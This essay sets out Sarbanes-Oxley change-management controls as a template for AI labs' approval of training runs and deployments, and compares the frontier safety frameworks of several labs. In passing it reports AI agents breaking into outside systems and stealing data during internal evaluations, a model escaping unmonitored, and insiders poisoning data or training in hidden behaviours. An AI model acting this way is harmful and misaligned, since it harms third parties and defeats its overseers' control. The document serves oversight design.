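# Sarbanes-Oxley IT controls and change management as a template for AI lab approvals

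## What Sarbanes-Oxley requires and why it reaches computer systems

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) is a United States federal law on how public companies produce and check their accounts. Congress wrote it after a run of accounting frauds, and its best-known provisions hold a company's executives and outside auditor accountable for the internal procedures behind the published figures. Since software now produces nearly all of those figures, the procedures also cover who may log in to computer systems, who may change a program, and who must approve the change first. The resulting routine of written requests, independent approvals and tests is called change management. AI labs face a similar problem when they decide whether to train or release a large model, and companies have more than twenty years of experience, good and bad, with the finance version.

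### The frauds and the law

Enron, a Houston energy trader, kept debts and losses off its balance sheet by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron, and Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. In June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which made losses look like profits. Senior finance staff had told accountants to enter the adjustments in the ledger, and the accountants, who were authorized to use it, did so. Saylor Academy's *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* puts investors' losses from the scandals in the billions of dollars. Congress had been debating audit reform since Enron's collapse. It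 passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks of WorldCom's disclosure, and the Act became law on July 30, 2002.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, in each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that it fairly presents the company's condition. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiency, and about any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls. It is unclear how far signing restrains an executive who intends to deceive.

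Section 404(a) adds a yearly report in which management accepts responsibility for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) and assesses whether it works. ICFR means the processes a company uses to gain reasonable assurance that its published accounts are reliable. The assurance is only "reasonable" because no set of procedures catches everything. Still, under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing ICFR, a company's ICFR cannot be judged effective if it has even one material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught, so a company can have one even in a year when its accounts are correct.

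Section 404(b) requires the outside firm that audits the company's accounts to attest to, and report on, management's assessment of the controls.

Many public companies must do the assessment but not the attestation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, set out the current exemptions in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Attestation generally applies to companies with a public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, of $75 million or more. A company with annual revenue under $100 million is exempt if its float stays below $700 million. An "emerging growth company", a category Congress created in 2012 for firms in their first five years after listing, is also exempt if its revenue stays under $1.235 billion and it passes some further tests of size and debt. Section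 404 does not apply at all to registered investment companies or to private companies that file no reports with the SEC.

The same document proposes shrinking the requirement. Attestation would remain only for companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed reports for at least five years. The SEC estimates that about 19 percent of reporting companies would meet both conditions, and that these companies account for 93.5 percent of the market's total float. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026. Audit firms have a financial stake in the outcome. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that they could lose more than $400 million in fees if the SEC eases post-Enron audit rules. For AI labs, the five-year condition would matter more than the dollar threshold.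 A lab that listed its shares under the proposed rules would go five years before an outside auditor had to attest to its controls, whatever its valuation. Under the existing rules, a large company waits until roughly its second annual report.

### The SEC, the PCAOB and COSO

Before 2002 the American accounting profession largely regulated itself. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee it. The board is a nonprofit corporation and formally not a government agency. It registers the firms that audit public companies, sets the standards they must follow, inspects them and disciplines them. To protect the board's independence, Congress allowed only two of its five members to be current or former certified public accountants, and barred all five from taking money from an audit firm apart from fixed retirement payments. Public companies fund the board through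 a compulsory fee proportional to their market value.

The SEC oversees the PCAOB. Section 107 of the Act requires the SEC to approve almost every PCAOB rule before it takes effect, and section 109 requires it to approve the board's budget. The two bodies still work this way. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported that the SEC gave final approval on November 2, 2026 to the board's standard on quality control inside audit firms, six weeks before the standard was due to take effect.

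Neither regulator defines good internal control, so management chooses a recognised framework and the auditor must judge the company against the same one. Nearly all companies choose *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five American accounting and finance associations. The PCAOB uses it as the example in its model audit report. COSO divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, whether the people at the top take control seriously), risk assessment, control activities (approving a software change is one of many), information and communication, and monitoring.

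### An interest calculation and its rate table

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* gives the example of a program that calculates interest income using a table of rates. Suppose a lender has 2,000 loans of $100,000 each at 6 percent. For each loan, the program looks up the rate, multiplies, and books $6,000 a year, or $12 million in all. An auditor who has checked the calculation once has good reason to trust it next year, because a program, unlike a clerk, does not make mistakes from fatigue or carelessness.

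That trust holds only while nobody alters anything. If somebody changes the table entry from 6.0 to 6.5, reported income rises by $1 million, even though every multiplication is still correct. If somebody instead edits the program to calculate daily interest on a 360-day year when the loan contracts specify 365, reported income rises by about $83 a loan, or about $167,000 in total, and the change would be much harder to spot.

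The PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an automated control without repeating the previous year's detailed tests if the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since then. The auditor must also keep testing the company's broader controls over who can get into its programs, how staff alter them and how the computers run, and must find that those controls work. Audits of accounts spend so much effort on IT departments because a sound change procedure saves the auditor from rechecking hundreds of calculations, all of which a weak procedure would put in doubt.

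IT general controls govern who can access, change and run the computer systems that other controls depend on. Practitioners usually sort them into four groups.

| Family | What it governs | A failure at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Access to programs and data | Who can log in, and what they can see or alter | A loan officer can edit the rate table |
| Program development | How staff specify, build and test a new system before its first use | The interest program goes live and nobody has compared it with the loan contracts |
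| Program changes | How staff alter a system already in use | A programmer switches to a 360-day year and no one else looks |
| Computer operations | Whether scheduled jobs run, finish and recover from faults | The nightly interest job runs twice, or not at all |

The passage in *AS 2201* on skipping tests covers every family of controls except program development. The omission makes sense because the passage deals with programs the auditor has already examined in use.

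### Where the tickets and boards come from

Sarbanes-Oxley reaches computer systems indirectly, through the audit. Sections 302 and 404 don't mention software, and the Act doesn't prescribe change tickets (records of a requested change and its approvals) or approval boards. It requires an assessment of a company's controls and, for larger companies, an auditor's attestation. The auditor has to consider how computers could corrupt the accounts, and wants evidence that the controls work. A company that can produce a ticket with a name, a date and a test result therefore has an easier audit than one that can only offer assurances.

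The most explicit link in this chain is Appendix B of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, since renumbered as AS 2110. It directs auditors to understand the specific risks that IT creates, such as "unauthorized changes to systems or programs", "unauthorized changes to data in master files" (the lender's rate table would be one) and "inappropriate manual intervention". Another risk is that IT staff could gain more access than their jobs need, "thereby breaking down segregation of duties", which is the division of a process so that no one person controls all its critical stages. The list also includes "failure to make necessary changes to systems or programs", so a procedure strict enough to block necessary repairs is a risk to the accounts as well.

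The PCAOB describes the risks but not the procedures for managing them, so companies turned to two bodies of guidance that are older than the Act. The first, COBIT, is a catalogue of objectives for governing and managing IT, including managing changes. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and related professions, has published it since 1996. The second, ITIL, began in the 1980s as a British government collection of advice on running IT services. Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, including the change advisory board, a group that reviews proposed changes and approves them or advises whoever does. ITIL was written mainly to keep services running, and so more to prevent careless upgrades from taking systems down than to stop dishonest employees. This matters for anyone who borrows its procedures as a defence against insiders.

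The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, publishes the *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), known as FISCAM, which gives auditors a method for judging the design, implementation and operating effectiveness of controls on federal information systems. GAO produced the June 2026 edition jointly with the council of federal inspectors general to replace a two-year-old version. Federal agencies are not subject to section 404, so IT controls of this kind do not depend on Sarbanes-Oxley.

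A proposal to treat AI labs "like SOX" could therefore mean adopting working practices from COBIT, ITIL and auditing, which any lab could do immediately, or it could mean a legal duty to let an outsider test whether the lab follows them. A lab could keep all the change tickets those practices call for and never face that test. A stock market listing would not extend the duty to model training in general, because section 404 covers only financial reporting. At a listed AI lab, it would cover the system that meters customers' usage and bills them, but it would cover a decision to train a model only to ensure that the cost was recorded correctly.

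### Preventing and detecting, errors and insiders

Preventive controls aim to stop an error or fraud from occurring, and detective controls aim to find one that has already occurred. The PCAOB notes that effective systems often combine them. Requiring a second employee's approval before the lender's software accepts a new interest rate is a preventive control. Comparing the rate table with the signed loan contracts each week is a detective control.

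The PCAOB writes of "errors or fraud" together through most of *AS 2201*, but it also warns that controls are usually more likely to miss a misstatement that comes from fraud, and that collusion or improper management override can defeat them. An employee who types 6.5 for 6.0 by accident isn't trying to hide it, so a second reader with the contract in hand will probably notice, even if the reader is a friend. Someone who means to inflate income can choose a friend as the reader, describe the change as routine, or ignore the form and edit the database directly.

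The same approval step therefore has to meet two different standards. It needs a competent, attentive reviewer to catch errors. For protection against an insider, it matters more that nobody can bypass the reviewer and that the insider cannot edit the record of who did what.

### Training runs and deployments

The events that call for approval at an AI lab, such as training runs and deployments, are rather different from an edit to a rate table. A training run is a computing job that creates or substantially alters an AI model, and the largest runs use very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. Deployment means making a model available to outside users. It often follows internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff and systems get access to the model.

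In IT control terms, a training run most resembles program development, and a deployment resembles a change to production, the live system that real users or accounts depend on. The comparison is imperfect. A reviewer can read the lender's interest program line by line before it goes live, but nobody can tell from a training plan how a model will behave, so much of the testing has to wait until the run has produced something to test. Internal deployment also blurs the boundary between test systems and production, because a model that writes the lab's own code is already acting on systems that matter, even if no customer has used it.

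Both aims carry over to an AI lab. Errors would include an engineer starting a run on the wrong dataset, or a team releasing a model with a safety filter switched off. Insider misuse would include a researcher starting an unapproved run, training a hidden behaviour into a model, or stealing a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A form with two signatures would probably catch the wrong dataset if the signatories checked it. It would not stop a run for which the researcher never filed a form, unless the computing cluster only starts jobs that have an approval on record. Detecting a problem later is also less useful to a lab in some of these cases. If the lender finds the false rate in time, its accountants can correct the ledger before the annual report goes out, but a lab that discovers a theft of weights cannot recover every copy.

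## The path of one change from request to release

Suppose a software company sells a year's subscription for $1,200. Its revenue-recognition program, which calculates how much of each contract counts as income in each month, divides the price by twelve and books $100 a month. Then the sales department starts adding three free months. Customers now get fifteen months of service for $1,200, so the company should book $80 a month. Unless someone changes the program, it will keep booking $100. Across 10,000 such contracts, that overstates revenue by $200,000 a month for a year and leaves nothing to book in the last three months.

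FISCAM, GAO's federal audit manual, sets out the route for such a change in four controls, CM.02.01.01 to CM.02.01.04. The first requires a process that identifies who does what, which kinds of change it covers and which records the organisation keeps. The other three cover authorisation, impact analysis and testing. The manual doesn't bind private software companies, but the sample controls in KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for companies under Sarbanes-Oxley, fit the same sequence.

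### From ticket to live system

The revenue accounting manager, who spotted the error, opens a change ticket. The sample form in the *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021), from the federal standards agency NIST, has fields for a description of the change, the reason for it, the other systems it will affect, what will happen if nobody makes it, and how to undo it. Without a ticket, a programmer can misremember a spoken request, and a year later nobody can say who asked for what.

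The finance director, who is responsible for the revenue system, and an IT manager then decide whether to spend programming time on the request. Under CM.02.01.02, management must authorise a software change before development starts. The record consists of their dated decision and a specification to divide the price by the months of service, including free months. GAO also has auditors consider whether the documents let them trace source code back to the requirements of an authorised change. New code that serves no requirement suggests carelessness or misconduct. This step is meant to stop work that nobody requested, including a programmer's private additions.

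A security analyst works out how the change will affect the systems around it. CM.02.01.03 requires security and privacy analyses, which the organisation must document, approve and circulate before the change goes live. The analyst finds a problem with the new formula, which uses each contract's end date from the sales system. A salesperson who edited that date could change reported monthly revenue, which was not possible under the old formula. For example, shortening a contract from fifteen months to twelve would add $20 a month. In a memo, the analyst recommends locking the date once the customer has signed. Impact analysis is meant to catch this kind of failure, in which a correct program creates a weakness elsewhere.

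The programmer writes the new formula on a development system. A code repository stores each saved version with its author and time, so anyone can compare versions or go back to an earlier one. Another FISCAM control, CM.02.04.01, checks that development, test and production systems are separate, which keeps half-finished work away from real accounts.

Someone other than the programmer should do the testing, which is meant to catch a program that does what its programmer intended but still produces wrong figures. CM.02.01.04 calls for a test plan, results, and a list of flaws with dates for fixing them. It also calls for made-up transactions that cover the conditions the program is likely to meet in production, because testing on live data has its own risks. Here the tester tries a twelve-month contract, a fifteen-month contract, one that starts mid-month and one the customer cancels in the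 fourth month. The tester also checks that the monthly amounts for each completed contract add up to $1,200. A fourteen-month contract fails because the program rounds to $85.71 a month and loses six cents. The programmer fixes the rounding, and the tester runs everything again.

The ticket now goes back for approval to release. In one of KPMG's sample controls, the ticketing system sends a change to its business owner and IT owner only after the change has all the required test sign-offs. Their approval should name the exact version. This step stops the company from releasing a version that failed its tests, or one that passed but would go live on the last night of the quarter.

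A member of the production support team installs the program. KPMG gives examples in which only support staff, not developers, can do this, and another in which software installs the change automatically once all the approvals are on record. Either way, a log records what went live and when. If programmers could install their own changes, they could have one version tested and approved and then install a different one.

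After the first month-end, an accountant recalculates a sample of contracts by hand, and an IT reviewer compares the live system with the list of approved tickets. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the NIST control behind this step, under which organisations monitor and review their change activity and keep the records for a period they choose. FISCAM suggests using cryptographic hashes to spot unauthorised changes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The reviewer should start from the live system and look for matching tickets, because starting from the tickets would miss any change that has none.

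### Why authorisation to build and approval to release are separate

The same two managers sign twice, with different information each time. They authorise the build before any code exists, so they can judge only whether the company needs the change and whether the specification describes it properly. By the time they approve the release, they have a finished program and test results, and can judge whether the program does everything in the specification and nothing else.

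If a company kept only the release approval, programmers could build what they liked and write the specification afterwards to match. Managers might also discover that a change was a mistake only after the money had been spent and while the sales department was waiting for it. With only the authorisation to build, the company would have to trust that the program matched the plan.

A mistaken release is also much more serious than a mistaken authorisation, because it can misstate the accounts. A mistaken authorisation only wastes a few weeks of a programmer's time, since code on a development system cannot change the ledger. Finance can therefore be fairly relaxed about what people build, as long as it is strict about what goes live.

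### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One morning in 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an incomplete software installation. The fullest account is in the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1, Knight wrote new code for its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. Knight meant the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete,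 and it did not retest Power Peg without it.

The installation began on July 27 and was done in stages across eight servers. A technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

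Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which caused orders carrying the reused flag to set off Power Peg on those servers too.

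The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have caught the missed server and averted the losses. That is plausible if the second technician compares the hashes of the files on all eight servers, because one would differ. A technician who only reads "installed on all servers" on a ticket will probably sign it. The order describes no dishonesty behind the faulty installation, so the case is evidence about preventing errors and only weak evidence about stopping dishonest insiders.

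Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its systems could send other erroneous orders.

The case did not fall under Sarbanes-Oxley, which governs financial reporting, because a company can lose $460 million through bad software and still report the loss accurately. The SEC acted under its market access rule, which requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders and to have their chief executive certify those controls every year. It also found that Knight had broken rules on short selling. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under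 the market access rule. That rule applies to the activity of sending orders to an exchange, whether or not the broker's accounts are right. A legal duty to control training runs would likewise have to apply to the activity itself.

### The same steps for a model

Large training runs and deployments can follow the same eight steps. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model.

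| Step | Revenue program | Large training run | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The accounting manager opens a ticket | Researchers write a proposal | A product team names a candidate model and its intended users |
| Authorisation to build | Managers commit programmers | Managers grant the compute request | Managers commit staff to prepare the release |
| Impact analysis | An analyst traces the effects on connected systems | Staff forecast the model's capabilities and check that security is adequate for them | Staff work out how users could misuse the model |
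| Build | A programmer writes code on a development system | Engineers launch the run | Engineers add filters, usage limits and monitoring |
| Test | A tester runs made-up contracts | Evaluators test checkpoints during the run | Evaluators test the candidate model with its safeguards on |
| Approval to release | Managers approve the tested version | Managers decide who inside the lab may use the finished model | Managers approve release to outside users |
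| Migration | Support staff install the program | Engineers move the weights to secure storage and internal services | Engineers open access, perhaps to a few users first |
| Review afterwards | Reviewers compare the live system with the tickets | Reviewers compare the cluster's job logs with the approvals | Staff monitor use and withdraw the model if necessary |

The deployment column fits fairly well because a lab can test a candidate model, release it to a few users and withdraw it, much as the software company could with its program. The training column fits badly at the build step. An unreleased revenue program has no effect, and the company can abandon it at no further cost, but a training run puts capabilities into the model's weights before anyone decides whether to release it.

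METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes risks that arise before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, the lab's own staff can misuse it, and a model acting as an agent can pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. A test just before public release does nothing about these risks. METR also argues that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. Withdrawing a model from public use ends the risk from outside users, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if training has stopped. Deleting the weights would remove that risk if no copy has left the lab, but a lab that has spent months and a great deal of money producing them has a strong incentive to keep them.

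Testing an AI model can also do damage, whereas testing is the safe part of the accounting process. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent broke into outside systems and stole information during OpenAI's internal evaluation of its models, one of which was still unreleased. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes another case, which followed a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner about the setup. A release gate would have come too late to prevent either incident.

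Approval before a training run launches therefore has to serve some of the purposes that release approval serves in finance. Approvers cannot tell from a training plan how the model will behave, so they rely on a forecast and need further chances to stop the run as evidence comes in.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a set of such chances for a hypothetical AI project run by the United States government. A board would vote before pre-training (the long first stage of training), before post-training (the later stages that refine the model's abilities and behaviour), before internal deployment, and each time the model was to get access to more systems, data or computing power. For each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for a particular setting.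 Approval would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. A lab racing competitors would find pauses hard to accept, and the proposal relies on the government project having no commercial rivals.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing an outside regulator in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need permission to start. The paper argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little burden, since companies already assess risk when planning a run. This seems right for notification but less convincing for permission, because a company that has reserved thousands of chips pays for every week it waits for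 an answer.

### What an approval record for a training run should contain

The sample form from NIST has sixteen fields, followed by the decision, the reasons for any refusal and the signatures. Many of the fields would carry over to a training run, but the form has nowhere to put computing power, training data or access to the finished product. An adapted version might look like this for an imaginary run:

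| Field | Example entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a successor to the lab's coding model | Reviewers can notice when someone uses the model for something else |
| Effect of not running it | The current model stays in service and a product launch slips by three months | Approvers see what a refusal would cost |
| Compute budget | 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours | The cluster ends the job at the limit |
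| Data | Named datasets with versions and hashes; no virology papers | Reviewers can detect a wrong or altered dataset |
| Expected capability | Predicted score ranges on named tests, including hacking and biology | A score above the range prompts a pause |
| Stopping conditions | Listed test results and security events, and who may halt the run | Staff on a night shift know when to act |
| Access to weights | Twelve named engineers and the evaluation service | Security staff can compare access logs with the list |
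| Exact configuration | Hash of the training code, the settings and the data list | The cluster starts only a job that matches |
| Back-out plan | Who deletes or locks the checkpoints if the lab abandons the run | No half-trained model sits unguarded |
| Decision | Names, date, reasons and any conditions, for refusals as well | Later reviewers can judge the judgement |

The entry for expected capability will often be wrong, and those errors are part of what makes it useful. If researchers write down beforehand that a model should solve between 20 and 35 percent of a set of hacking problems, and a checkpoint solves 60 percent, everyone can see that the approvers accepted a different risk from the one they now have. Without a written forecast, people could easily decide afterwards that 60 percent was roughly what they had expected.

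Stopping should be easier than starting. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately, with increasingly senior approval needed the longer the halt lasts. The proposal accepts that somebody could abuse this power to sabotage a project, and relies on senior approval to limit the damage. Knight shows why staff need to know when to stop a system. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and the SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

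The exact configuration is the field most like the version number on a software release, but it is awkward to apply because engineers adjust long runs as they go. For instance, they may restart from a checkpoint after a hardware fault or change a setting when training becomes unstable. If every adjustment required a new approval, people would soon find ways around the form. The record would have to list which settings may vary and by how much, and each adjustment would have to be logged against the original approval. Knight's eighth server is a reason to also check that every machine is running the approved configuration.

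A dishonest insider can write an innocent purpose and a modest forecast. The compute limit, the access list and the configuration hash are harder to evade if software enforces them and the insider cannot administer that software. Even then, a matching hash proves only that the job is the one the approvers saw. The hash will still match if a researcher has hidden a few thousand harmful examples in a dataset of billions and the approvers have accepted the dataset.

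## How AI labs approve training runs and deployments today

An AI lab's nearest equivalent to a change-management policy is its frontier safety framework, a public document in which the lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. The companies describe the capabilities in detail, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, but most are much vaguer about who has to approve a model and when.

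### Who recommends, decides and overrules

OpenAI separates advising on a deployment from approving it. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them under an appendix to the framework.

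That committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and its remit also covers the for-profit company. Some of its power comes from concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in all. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The Delaware terms also let the committee halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit.

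Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member designated to carry out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any plans that depend on it. The board learns of their decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

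The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because every lab can make this argument at once, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to believe it. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", and the two officers have an interest in the answer.

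Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a committee or a single vice-president. Its section on governance is three sentences long. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls that section thin and points out that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Google may well have a precise internal procedure of the kind a financial auditor would ask to see, but it has not published one.

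| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | A planned deployment, or a model reaching a capability threshold | A Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for a significantly riskier model | The first external deployment; later versions with important new capabilities |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts | Not stated |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
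| Who can overrule | The board, which acts on safety through its committee | Board and Trust hold approval in one case; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Approval to launch a training run | Not in the framework; guidelines of September 2026 add it for some runs | No separate step; the Officer approves "relevant" development decisions | No separate step |
| Internal deployment | Partly covered | Covered for the riskiest models | Covered for high-risk uses, and only for some risks |
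| Published record | Test findings with each frontier release | Risk Reports with redactions | No regular record of decisions promised |

Microsoft, Meta and xAI published their frameworks in 2025. Microsoft's procedure looks most like a change ticket. Staff send the executives in charge of AI governance a written recommendation with test results from before and after safeguards were added. They must also argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. xAI sets numerical targets on named tests but doesn't say who decides whether a model that misses them can still be released.

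| | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | Tests during and after pre-training, and before deployment | A planned release | Tests before release |
| Who recommends | Staff who assess the model | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Not stated |
| Who decides | Executive officers or their delegates | "A leadership team" | Not stated; "risk owners" handle particular risks |
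| Who can overrule | The board has oversight; no veto described | Not stated | Not stated |
| Approval to launch a training run | None; development pauses if Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough | None; development stops at the highest risk level | None |
| Internal deployment | No separate step | Access narrows to a small team at high risk levels | No separate step |
| Published record | Risk classification and test results | No record of decisions promised | Some test results, at the company's choice |

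None of the six companies promises to publish how often it refuses a model or sends one back, or whether its decision-makers followed the advice they received. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether an approval process ever ends in refusal. The frameworks also seldom define how sure anyone must be to approve a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, credits the 2025 version with clearer thinking about tests and safeguards but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards.

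### Training runs and internal use

Labs built these procedures around release to the public. At Google DeepMind, for example, a model that could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack needs deployment safeguards only before it goes to outside users. Staff can use it and researchers can continue training it without those safeguards, provided the weights are secure enough. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the governance function must also clear "high-risk" internal deployments, but not further development.

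Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, but the company may publish its analysis well after staff have begun using them. Suppose it deploys a model internally on March 1 and determines on March 20 that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage than any it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish, and by the April 19 deadline staff could have used the model for seven weeks. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. For the public, these disclosures are a detective control. Any preventive control would be the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, but the policy doesn't specify which internal deployments need it.

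A change ticket follows one change, while a Risk Report describes all the covered models on a given date. The report therefore suits risks that arise from several models together, but it is a poor way to find out who approved a particular run.

OpenAI moved closer to approving individual runs in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal testing. It also had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development regardless of release plans. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The largest planned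 run of this kind stayed on hold. OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and it judged each workload separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI's earlier precautions depended on its forecast of what a model could do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the monitoring system was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. A rule that applies strict controls only to models the lab already considers dangerous will miss a model the lab has misjudged. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for evaluations with tools, on models above a set capability level. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing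 power as running the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Bu (卜) describes the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The team responsible for a run writes its safety case. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the first team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically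 if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

This is the closest any of the six companies has come to the authorisation step in finance. It is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework* in one respect, because the head of safety can stop a run without anyone else's agreement, whereas the framework lets leadership reject the advisory group's advice. The dissenting report is a good defence against honest error because its author's job is to find fault. The automatic pause, and a rule that nobody may be able to alter the logs of what models did, would protect more against an insider. But every reviewer with a veto is an executive of the company that wants the run. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not pre-training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November,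 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

A procedure like this needs people with the time and standing to write critical reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Later that year OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that safety staff need well-defined internal procedures and can't work if they have to guess where the limits are. The letter gives only their side of the dispute.

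Misuse by insiders gets much less attention in these frameworks than mistakes or misuse by customers. Google DeepMind considers that background checks and access restrictions already deal with staff who might misuse a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. Anthropic's recommendations go furthest. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a lab's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to it alone. Its own plan for such models is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.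 This could reveal a training run that nobody had approved.

### What the law requires

The first laws on frontier AI adopted much of this approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

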